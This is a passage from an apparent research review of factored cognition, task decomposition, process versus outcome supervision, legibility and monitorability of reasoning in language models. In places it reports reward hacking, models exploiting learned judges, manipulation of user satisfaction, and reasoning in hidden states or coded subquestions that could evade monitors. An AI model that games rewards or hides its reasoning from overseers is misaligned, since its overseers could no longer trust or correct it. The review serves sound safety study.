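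The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. One line of their program mishandled the first digit of a number, and the bug was still there at the last player's turn. A ten-minute turn was too short to understand a program of that size and search it for a mistake. One participant recalled sometimes needing a whole turn just to read the problem and ten pages of notes. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which requires no knowledge of the rest of the puzzle.

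The organisers did not think this refuted factored cognition. In a progress update, Ought (2018) explained that players needed several attempts to learn to set up the next person's work instead of rushing ahead themselves. Some could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and few could be confident that the strangers before them had left no bugs. According to the update, players took 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. Nobody timed the same people working alone, but 70 minutes is within the range a single player would have needed, so many of the failures were probably unfinished attempts.

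The relay also tested only part of the hypothesis. Factored cognition requires people to solve a piece of a problem without knowing what the piece is for. The relay limited each person's time, but every player could see the original problem and everything earlier players had written.

### Trees of people

Ought's web application Mosaic restricted people to working in small separate pieces. A participant saw one question in a separate workspace and could answer it or ask subquestions, which went to other participants. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people used it in seven one-hour sessions, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

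A question that took one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when it was split among a group. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought the 90-second limit had caused a frantic pace and that it would be better to limit how much people could read and write, to perhaps 400 characters. It also added "oracles", participants with full information who answered the subquestions that nobody doubted a group could solve.

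In the update, Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition "seems neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the experiments had not yet reached the central difficulty of the problem. That seems right, because a reader can answer an SAT question with concepts they already have, so nobody in the tree had to build up a theory that was new to all of them.

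Testing that would require far more people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a tree in which each person has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. With real people in place of copies, one full level of delegation would take about 25 hours of work. If each of those 100 assistants also had 100 assistants, the tree would contain 10,101 people and take about 2,500 hours. The seven Mosaic sessions used about 50 hours in total, including strategy discussions.

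Rohin Shah did not expect a small group of people to solve a hard textbook exercise this way without additional tricks. He thought iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate that. In his view, Ought had chosen tests whose success would support a safety argument but whose failure would not show that factored cognition was impossible. This is fair to Ought, but it means that no affordable experiment with people could count strongly against the hypothesis.

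One way to get a larger tree is to record what people do and reuse it. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated this with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. He worked through two short expressions by asking and answering subquestions, while the software stored each action. The software could then evaluate every other expression in the language by reusing those actions, without a person. Like Hubinger's Turing-machine proofs, this shows that small pieces can carry out any computation. But Elkins already knew the procedure he was entering, so the demonstration leaves open whether people working in small pieces could have discovered it.

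In 2019, Ought moved from having participants produce answers to having them check the work of experts. One study split the evaluation of arguments about film reviews into single steps. Participants could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of only one to five steps. Debates end with the same kind of judgement, so this is a problem for them too. By 2022, Ought was publishing tools for splitting work among language models.

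### What early language models gained and lost

The research group EleutherAI tested whether splitting arithmetic problems into steps helped GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, solve them. The model either had to state the result of an expression such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 at once or could rewrite the expression one operation at a time, starting with the innermost brackets. EleutherAI gave it ten worked examples to follow.

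With one level of nesting, the model was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With two levels, the figures were 39% and 4%, and with three levels, 17% and 2%. The relative advantage of working in steps grew, but success still became rare. At three levels, about 80% of steps contained mistakes, and nearly half the responses were malformed, often because the brackets no longer matched. The model had to copy the rest of the expression at every step, so the steps became harder as the problem grew.

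EleutherAI also had separate calls to GPT-3 evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions, so that each question branched into several. Accuracy was 22% with one level of nesting and 0.9% with three, compared with 2.8% and zero without splitting. On word problems, worked solutions gave no clear benefit. The model scored 22.5% on questions with five possible answers, where guessing would score about 20%. The researchers suspected that the written solutions skipped the conceptual leaps, such as recognising that a problem calls for multiplying speed by time. The word problems also had no single rule for splitting them into easily understood steps, like the one the researchers had supplied for the arithmetic tests.

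Summarising books is closer to the work amplification is meant for. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels that were too long for it to read at once. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. Human labellers wrote example summaries or compared two summaries of the same text, without needing to have read the book. Collecting feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

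People who had read the books then rated the finished summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, and just over 15% received 5. Some human summaries received the same scores. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people and tended to read like lists of events. They also scored far lower than the same model's work on individual passages, because errors from every level ended up in the final text. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on its first branch.

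Some errors came from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also note that a clue in a mystery may look unimportant until much later, and that a growing resentment may show only in details too small to include in any chapter summary. They suggest that a learned way of dividing the book could fix some of these problems, but perhaps not all.

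One writer on factored cognition proposes that a good subproblem has a short, useful answer. In chess, the answer to "How good is this bishop move?" may be "terrible", and the person who asked needs to know nothing else. But someone who studies the whole position for an hour comes away with many half-formed ideas that are hard to pass on. The resentment in a novel is hard to pass on for a similar reason, because a reader of one chapter doesn't know which details will matter and can't pass on all of them. In the book experiment, a person could easily understand every piece and trace a claim in the summary back to the text, but the tree mostly lost the connections between the pieces.

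### The cost of separation

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss more directly. It compared three ways for an Anthropic model to reason through 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model reasoned step by step as it liked. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered them, all in one text. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a separate context without seeing the original question, then combined the answers.

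The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning determined the answer. If they cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake and the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on the reasoning. To test for hidden influences, they added misleading material to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Measure | Free step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
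|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Accuracy barely fell when the model wrote subquestions, but it fell by about four points when the model answered each one separately. On elementary science questions, the separate version scored 85.7%, below the 88.0% the model scored when it saw example answers and wrote out no reasoning. However, the separate version's reasoning reflected much more accurately how the model had reached its answer. The model chose the subquestions itself, but it imitated 14 examples that Radhakrishnan and colleagues had built up and corrected by hand.

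This is good evidence that isolation made that model slower and less accurate on questions it could already answer fairly well. It does not show what would happen on questions beyond the model's unaided ability, where amplification is supposed to help. For iterated amplification, the lost accuracy matters more than the extra time, because distillation trains the finished model to answer without the intermediate steps, but the model still learns the mistakes.

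### Compounding errors and voting

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each correct with probability *p*, and one mistake anywhere ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing the task is

pⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting every step right is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Many real tasks tolerate some errors. For example, a transit planner can misjudge one small cost and still recommend the better design. But one bad step can make a long proof or program fail, as it did with the relay players' program.

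Repeating each step can repair this. One method keeps asking for fresh answers until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose there is only one plausible wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that elects the right answer, and swap all the right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence that elects the wrong answer, and since the original had *k* more right votes than wrong ones, it was more likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. The chance that the vote gets a step right is therefore

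1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the result is wrong about once in 970,000 steps. A task of about a million steps then succeeds roughly a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises this to about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step if the conditions hold.

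Most importantly, the right answer must be more common than the wrong one. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a correct result to about 23%. The errors must also be independent, and copies of one model or one person are likely to share some mistakes. Someone also has to be able to tell when two answers agree, which is easy for a number or a chess move but much harder for a paragraph explaining what a theory means.

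Small pieces make voting much cheaper. If each vote covered a run of 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step, hardly any runs would be fully correct, and getting two correct runs would usually take an enormous number of attempts. Such a system would cost more than 10,000 times as much as one that voted on every step, according to the cost formula in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025).

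### A million correct moves

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had usually failed beyond five or six discs.

The researchers used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. Each call received the overall strategy, the current positions of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system accepted an answer only when it led by three votes, and discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format because these were signs of errors in the model's reasoning. It completed the puzzle without an error.

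Most mistakes were independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious responses greatly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. In a task with less uniform steps, a single step that the model usually gets wrong would make the system fail.

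A person could understand and check every piece, and the result far exceeded what the same kind of model had managed alone. This refutes the simple argument that long chains of small steps must fail because errors accumulate. It is much weaker evidence about a capability ceiling, because the researchers put the strategy in the prompt. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from the insight needed to find one. A short conventional program also solves the puzzle, although the test was not about writing one.

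Meyerson and colleagues also had models propose ways of splitting a task and vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but multiplication is another task with a known rule. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable way of being split, or have one that would take too much computation to find. Voting could help a group choose between two plans for a textbook on general relativity, but only if most of its members could recognise the better plan.

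### Models that choose the pieces

In the newer systems, a model decides how to divide the work. *Recursive Language Models* keeps a long text outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to inspect the text, split it and send the pieces to copies of itself or to a smaller model, which return their answers to the program. A loop in the code can make thousands of these calls.

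The researchers tested this on questions that require information from nearly every line of a long text. GPT-5 scored 44 alone and 56 with calls to the smaller GPT-5 mini. On a harder version, in which the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, it scored 0.1 alone and 58 with the calls. With the programming environment but no further calls to a model, GPT-5 scored 36 on the first task and 44 on the second, so delegation was essential to the improvement on the first task but accounted for only part of it on the second.

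They also gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. In one version, the model had to work out how to split the problems on its own, and in another, the prompt included explicit hints.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Model chooses the split | With hints on how to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
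| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it had to choose how to split a problem than when it worked in the ordinary way. With hints, it did better than the ordinary model in every subject. The poor results therefore came from the model dividing the problems badly, not from the problems being indivisible. This supports the caution that a failed attempt at decomposition is weak evidence that a problem can't be decomposed. But the success with hints is also weaker evidence for factored cognition, because the test's designers had built each problem out of parts and the hints described how to use that structure.

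Adding more levels of delegation had mixed effects. GPT-5's score on the task about pairs rose from 58 with one level to 76 with three. The score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48 to 32 on the simpler task, largely because it made programming errors that spread through the calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, also reported that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and far more text. A tree of calls can therefore get worse as it grows, much as Wentworth feared, unless the model at each position is reliable enough.

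### When seeing less helps

Restricting what each worker sees can also help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* compares two models that learn from the same worked solutions. One reads the entire solution so far, while the other reads only the current subproblem and the answers returned to it. For example, to compute add(square(double(2)), 1) while keeping only the last digit, the second model opens a separate context for the square, which opens another for the double. The double returns 4, the square returns 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

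The restricted model needed fewer examples to solve new problems like those in training, but the unrestricted model caught up when it had enough data. The unrestricted model's accuracy collapsed when solutions were only slightly longer than those in training, while the restricted model remained accurate on much longer ones. The unrestricted model had learned shortcuts. For instance, if an intermediate value often happened to equal the final answer during training, the model could learn to copy that value instead of working out the answer.

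The researchers prove that a model which sees everything can always imitate one that sees less, with little increase in size. It had trouble learning the right rule, since a shortcut may be simpler and fit the training data just as well. This is a reason not to assume that fewer constraints always produce a more capable system. The argument applies when each subproblem contains everything needed to solve it, but the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* did not, and hiding the rest of the chapter caused the error.

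### Teams against a single model

Many commercial and research systems now give a task to a team of AI agents. A team often does better than one agent, but it also tends to use more computation, so a fair comparison requires both to use the same amount.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions whose answers depend on several linked facts. The models worked alone and in five kinds of team, with a fixed allowance of tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single model answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average. A team in which a planner split the question into ordered steps scored 37.6%, and a team that worked on separate subtasks in parallel, the design closest to factored cognition, scored 34.2%. At 100 tokens, too few for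 much useful reasoning, several kinds of team did better than the single model. At every larger allowance, the single model was best or statistically tied for best.

Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model can see, and M the messages that team members produce from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

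where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it came from. This describes what happened to the resentment in the novel quite well. But the theorem compares ideal readers who can extract everything the text implies. For a hard mathematical problem, the question alone already determines the answer, and the inequality gives no indication of which system will find it. Tran and Kiela themselves expect teams to become competitive when a single model uses its context badly, for example because the text is long or full of distractions. This fits the results on very long texts.

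Other comparisons, re-analysed in *PACE* (2026), show smaller differences, and whether the team does better depends on what it is compared with. In one set of 107 comparisons, teams beat a single model in 42% of cases when it answered once, but in only 25% when it voted among several of its own answers, although the study reported the voting model's scores in a way that favoured it. *PACE* also reports that, at comparable computation in another study, debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points and a "mixture of agents", in which models build on one another's answers, beat it by 2.7. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also finds that these two designs can use computation more efficiently than a single model if developers choose the number of agents and rounds well.

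However, agents in a debate or a mixture usually all read the whole question, so their success is weak evidence about working in small separate pieces. *WybeCoder* (2026) is more relevant because it compared having one agent work through a task with splitting the proof into subgoals. The models had to write programs and machine-checkable proofs that the programs were correct. Splitting was clearly better for Gemini 3 but worse for GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. The single agent was especially efficient when little computation was available. The subgoals made progress easy for people to follow, and a proof checker could confirm each one, but most of the work intended for amplification lacks this great help.

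Splitting the work thus usually hurt performance only modestly, and sometimes not at all. This is evidence against an extreme version of the ceiling argument, that readable pieces would be useless for hard work. But a single model could already attempt most of these tasks whole. An obstruction like Christiano's random function would appear only on a task that requires someone to learn more than any one piece allows.

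### Delegation learned from results

Models can also learn to delegate. In one experiment in *Recursive Language Models*, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final results. The model learned to divide each text without being shown how. It practised finding two items in texts of 64,000 tokens, and its skill carried over to finding eight items in texts of a million tokens.

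Learning which subtasks are worth creating is harder. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one model to fill every position in a tree and points out that success on subtasks doesn't show whether they were the right ones. An agent planning a railway could solve ten subtasks about station design perfectly without anyone asking whether passengers wanted the line. This is a version of the credit-assignment problem that Wentworth saw in companies. In the paper's proposed method, the agent that delegates a subtask writes weighted success criteria in ordinary language before the work starts, so it can't adjust them later to suit the result.

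A person can inspect written criteria, but the model writes them, and it learns to write whatever makes training succeed. A person might understand each of a hundred subquestions without seeing why those hundred, in that order, produce a good answer. The wording of a subquestion could also carry information that only another copy of the model would notice, as the Alignment Research Center feared when it considered rewarding a model for helping another AI.

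The ability of the workers matters too. When GPT-5 sends a question to GPT-5 mini, the smaller model answers using knowledge and intuitions that it learned from an enormous amount of text and that nobody has broken into steps. Unlike Yudkowsky's one-day workers, a language model has already learned about calculus, and probably about Hessian-free optimisation. A team of such models can divide the work whether or not a group can understand something that none of its members does.

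Delegation learned end to end is therefore evidence that hard tasks can be divided among capable models, which is a weaker claim than factored cognition. To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to choose a task that depends on a concept the workers lack and keep each worker's session too short to learn that concept. People would also have to choose the subquestions, or at least be able to explain why they were the right ones. Ought's experiments with people came closest to these conditions, but they covered only reading-comprehension questions, programming puzzles and arguments about film reviews.

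## Do models trained on results alone outperform models held to reasoning people can follow?

A model that learns to delegate by trial and error is rewarded for its final answer, however it divided the work, which is called *outcome supervision*. Under *process supervision*, developers reward individual reasoning steps, so someone must be able to tell good steps from bad ones. Amplification is closer to process supervision, because people are supposed to trust its answers on the basis of the reasoning behind them. If requiring reasoning that people can follow limits a system, models trained on results alone should outscore similar models held to that requirement. Researchers have made this comparison several times since 2022, mostly in mathematics, and the later results favour outcome supervision more than the early ones did.

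### The case for supervising steps

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) places systems on a line from supervision of outcomes to supervision of process. The game-playing program MuZero is near the outcome end. Its three networks are trained together to win games, so the one that looks like a model of how the game changes after each move may not represent the game in a way a person would recognise. The James Webb Space Telescope is near the process end. Its engineers had never watched a similar telescope unfold in space, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

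Many tasks allow either approach, or a mixture. Developers could train a model to give business advice using the returns from past hiring decisions and product launches, or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools. In a mixture, the supervisor narrows the options to several that look equally good, and an opaque predictor picks the one with the best expected returns.

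Ought preferred process supervision because it can work where nobody can collect results in time, as with the effects of a vaccine over 30 years, and because it gives a system no measured outcome to game.

But Ought conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better, "at least according to any one metric". If developers start with a system of understandable parts and adjust every part to raise the system's overall score, the parts soon stop doing the jobs their names suggest, and nobody can interpret them separately any more. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced early structured systems that performed much worse, and Ought knew of no way to make the structured systems competitive on standard tests.

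This concession is telling because it comes from an organisation devoted to process supervision, but it covers only performance on any single metric. A system can improve on a metric while getting worse at what people wanted from it. Ought hoped that process-based systems could also protect themselves by having one component reject changes that raised the score but made another component's role less clear. It acknowledged that this would work only within individual systems, and only if the line between clear and unclear roles was fairly sharp.

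### Two early comparisons in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to solve grade-school word problems. For process supervision, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, it generated solutions and was trained on those that reached the right number, whatever the steps. In both cases the model made 96 attempts at each test problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model trained on final answers.

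| Training and method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions, reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of supervision produced nearly the same number of right answers, but with outcome supervision, more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated six a day, then wrote that there are two days in a day and multiplied by two to get the correct answer of 12. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4%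 in the table would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

Outcome supervision needed far less labelling, since a final answer takes one to four tokens to write down and a full solution takes hundreds. The reward model also learned more than its labels contained. It was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its ratings of individual steps agreed with human judgements 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer.

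They also argued that mathematics may understate the difference between the two methods, because a wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards good steps as well. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. But process supervision needs someone who understands the task. Developers can optimise a computer chip's layout for power consumption and area without knowing how to lay one out, but judging each placement would take detailed expertise. They thought that people would need to understand more than they do now for process supervision to be competitive in general, perhaps with the help of amplification or debate.

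Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clear advantage for process supervision, using models built from GPT-4 and a much harder set of competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral. One reward model learned from these labels and another from final answers. Each reward model then picked the best of many attempts by a separate model at each problem. The step-trained reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent examinations that the models could not have seen, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

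Lightman and colleagues attribute this to more precise feedback. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 12, a label on the final answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Step labels show that the first 11 steps were sound and the twelfth was not. Most attempts at hard problems contain an error, so learning that another attempt failed provides little information.

The two reward models had trained on different data, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels again gave better results, and its lead grew with the amount of data. That may explain why Uesato and colleagues, who had far fewer step labels, found the two methods about equal. Lightman and colleagues described process supervision as having a negative alignment tax, meaning that choosing the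 safer method improved performance instead of reducing it. OpenAI hoped that process supervision would both perform better and be better aligned if the result held outside mathematics.

Step labels gave a real advantage, but the experiment tested them only for selecting good human-style solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained against either reward model, so it could not learn which steps they would wrongly reward. The labellers also knew each final answer and could follow every step. The experiment did not test whether a model trained at length on outcomes alone would find another style of solution.

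### Learning from results at scale

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek started from the hypothesis that human examples cap a model's performance. They pointed out that written solutions tend to leave out much of what makes reasoning work, such as going back to check a result. They trained a model called R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. They started with a model trained only to predict text, gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and rewarded it for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended.

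For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Training then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, A is about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every step in an answer gets that answer's A, including any dead ends. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward, so every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

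With only this crude signal, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often, although nobody had shown it how to check its work.

Guo and colleagues had also tried rewarding steps but gave up. Outside tidy calculations, they found it hard to define a single step and harder to tell whether it was correct. Human labels were too slow to collect, automatic labels were unreliable, and the model could exploit a learned judge of steps. They still found such judges good at ranking finished answers. Lightman and colleagues had tested judges on that same task, so the two results are compatible. Guo and colleagues added that their failures don't prove the approach can't work.

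Another abandoned attempt was closer to AlphaZero. The researchers split answers into parts, searched over the parts, and trained the model on what the search found. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position, and they could not train a model to evaluate half-finished answers well enough to guide the search.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the released model, R1, the researchers first trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. In later reinforcement learning, they added a reward equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language.

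| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese secondary-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Recent programming problems | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |

The model's mathematics scores fell sharply when it was first trained to reason readably, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. Further training restored the AIME score but did not fully restore the olympiad or science scores, while programming scores improved throughout. R1 also received some 800,000 further training examples and other rewards, so the last column doesn't show the effect of readability alone. A cleaner test compared a model with seven billion parameters with and without the language reward, changing nothing else. With the reward, mathematics scores hardly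 changed and programming scores fell slightly. However, the reward only made the language consistent, and reasoning entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

The same work contains a result in favour of imitation. The researchers trained one 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs and another of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone. The first scored 72.6% on the AIME and the second 47.0%. Imitation is evidently a very effective way to learn from a better teacher. Iterated amplification therefore depends on the amplified overseer being that teacher when no stronger model exists.

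Training on results also needs a reliable measure of the result. When Guo and colleagues used a learned model of helpfulness as the reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that R1 did not need rewards for intermediate reasoning steps because its tasks had checkable answers, and that rewarding results alone may not be enough for tasks such as creative writing.

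### The accuracy lost to checkable answers

*Legibility* is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how much accuracy a model gives up to be legible in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right became slower and less accurate.

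The researchers then trained the model, the *prover*, together with a much smaller *verifier* that estimates whether a solution is correct. In its honest role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its dishonest role, for wrong solutions that did. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers so that it would learn to reject the convincing wrong ones. They wanted the verifier to accept the honest prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong one that a dishonest prover of the same kind could devise.

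The honest prover became more accurate over the rounds, and by the end people could check its solutions as well as they could before any of this training. But it remained less accurate than the model rewarded only for correctness. OpenAI reported that its accuracy improved half as much. If training for correctness alone raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, for example, the honest prover would reach 65%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a *legibility tax*.

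These were grade-school problems, each with a short solution that a child can follow, so the lost half of the gain can't have depended on reasoning too deep for people to understand, and it isn't strong evidence for a ceiling. Some of the loss may have come from the set-up, since one network played both the honest and the dishonest prover, and the honest prover's accuracy dipped towards the end of each round as the dishonest one learned to give wrong answers. The experiment does show that training for results can destroy legibility even when the task doesn't require illegible reasoning, and that restoring legibility through training can sacrifice much of the gain in accuracy.

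The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked when the verifier's initial training used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover ended up weak and hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because a dishonest prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have prevented both problems. If the smallest verifier did fail because of its size, an overseer can be too weak for this kind of training to help, which is one more reason to amplify the human. The method also used known correct answers throughout, but amplification is meant for tasks that don't have them.

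One way to avoid the legibility tax is to train separate models for correctness and legibility. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver for correctness alone. They then leave it unchanged and train a second model, a translator, to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. The solver loses no accuracy because it is never trained to be legible. But the overseer checks the translator's reconstruction, so it can't verify a correct solution that the translator fails to put into checkable form. The reconstruction can also establish that an answer is right without revealing how the solver found it. That matters little for a mathematical answer but a good deal for a plan, where people also want to know what the system was trying to achieve.

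### Reasoning in words and in hidden states

Besides supervising a model's written reasoning, developers can read it for signs that the model is cheating or pursuing something it shouldn't. *Monitorability* is how well this works. Uesato and colleagues warned that the written steps need not match the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activity. Pressure on the written steps during training can also make them misleading.

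Process supervision puts training pressure on the reasoning steps, but a developer who wants to monitor those steps would do better to leave them alone. Guo and colleagues did both in one model. They based the helpfulness reward on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but based the harmlessness reward on the reasoning as well.

A model can also reason without words. Normally, a language model uses its internal state to choose one token, adds that token to the text, and reads the text back before choosing the next. A model that reasons in *hidden states* passes the internal state itself to the next step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, could hold up to 64,000 bits, although a model would not use all of them. Such a state might keep several partly developed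 possibilities open where a word would commit the model to one.

The drawback of hidden-state reasoning is that people can't write example steps for it or correct the model's own. Uesato and colleagues noted in 2022 that people can directly supervise reasoning steps in natural language, unlike repeated computation inside a network. If hidden-state reasoning turned out to be much stronger, process supervision and monitoring would have no readable steps to check.

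Iterated amplification would lose less, because its distilled model already answers without written reasoning. A developer could let that model do more computation in its hidden states and still train it on the amplified overseer's answers. The model might then reach those answers faster or copy them more accurately, but the overseer would still determine which answers training rewards.

### Models built around nameable concepts

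Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, disputes that a model must become weaker when its designers make it easier to understand. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The company labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can name, then built a layer for them into the model just before the point where it chooses its next words. The layer splits the model's internal state into three parts:

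h = k + u + ε

Here *k* holds the named concepts, *u* holds further concepts that the model discovered, and ε is whatever remains. The model's last stage is linear, so each part contributes separately to the score of every possible word. If the word "fever" scored 6, a developer might find that 4 points came from named medical concepts, 1.5 from discovered ones and 0.5 from the remainder. The developer could also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

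The company reports that the concept layer carried a small penalty, which did not grow as training computation increased more than a thousandfold. The layer makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up less than 1% of the largest current models. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison does not isolate the concept layer's effect, because a model trained with less computation should score lower anyway.

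Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that the models became easier to interpret as they grew, by four of the company's own measures. Larger models were better at detecting the named concepts and at keeping them separate from the discovered ones. With more training data, the model used a concept more as its human label would suggest.

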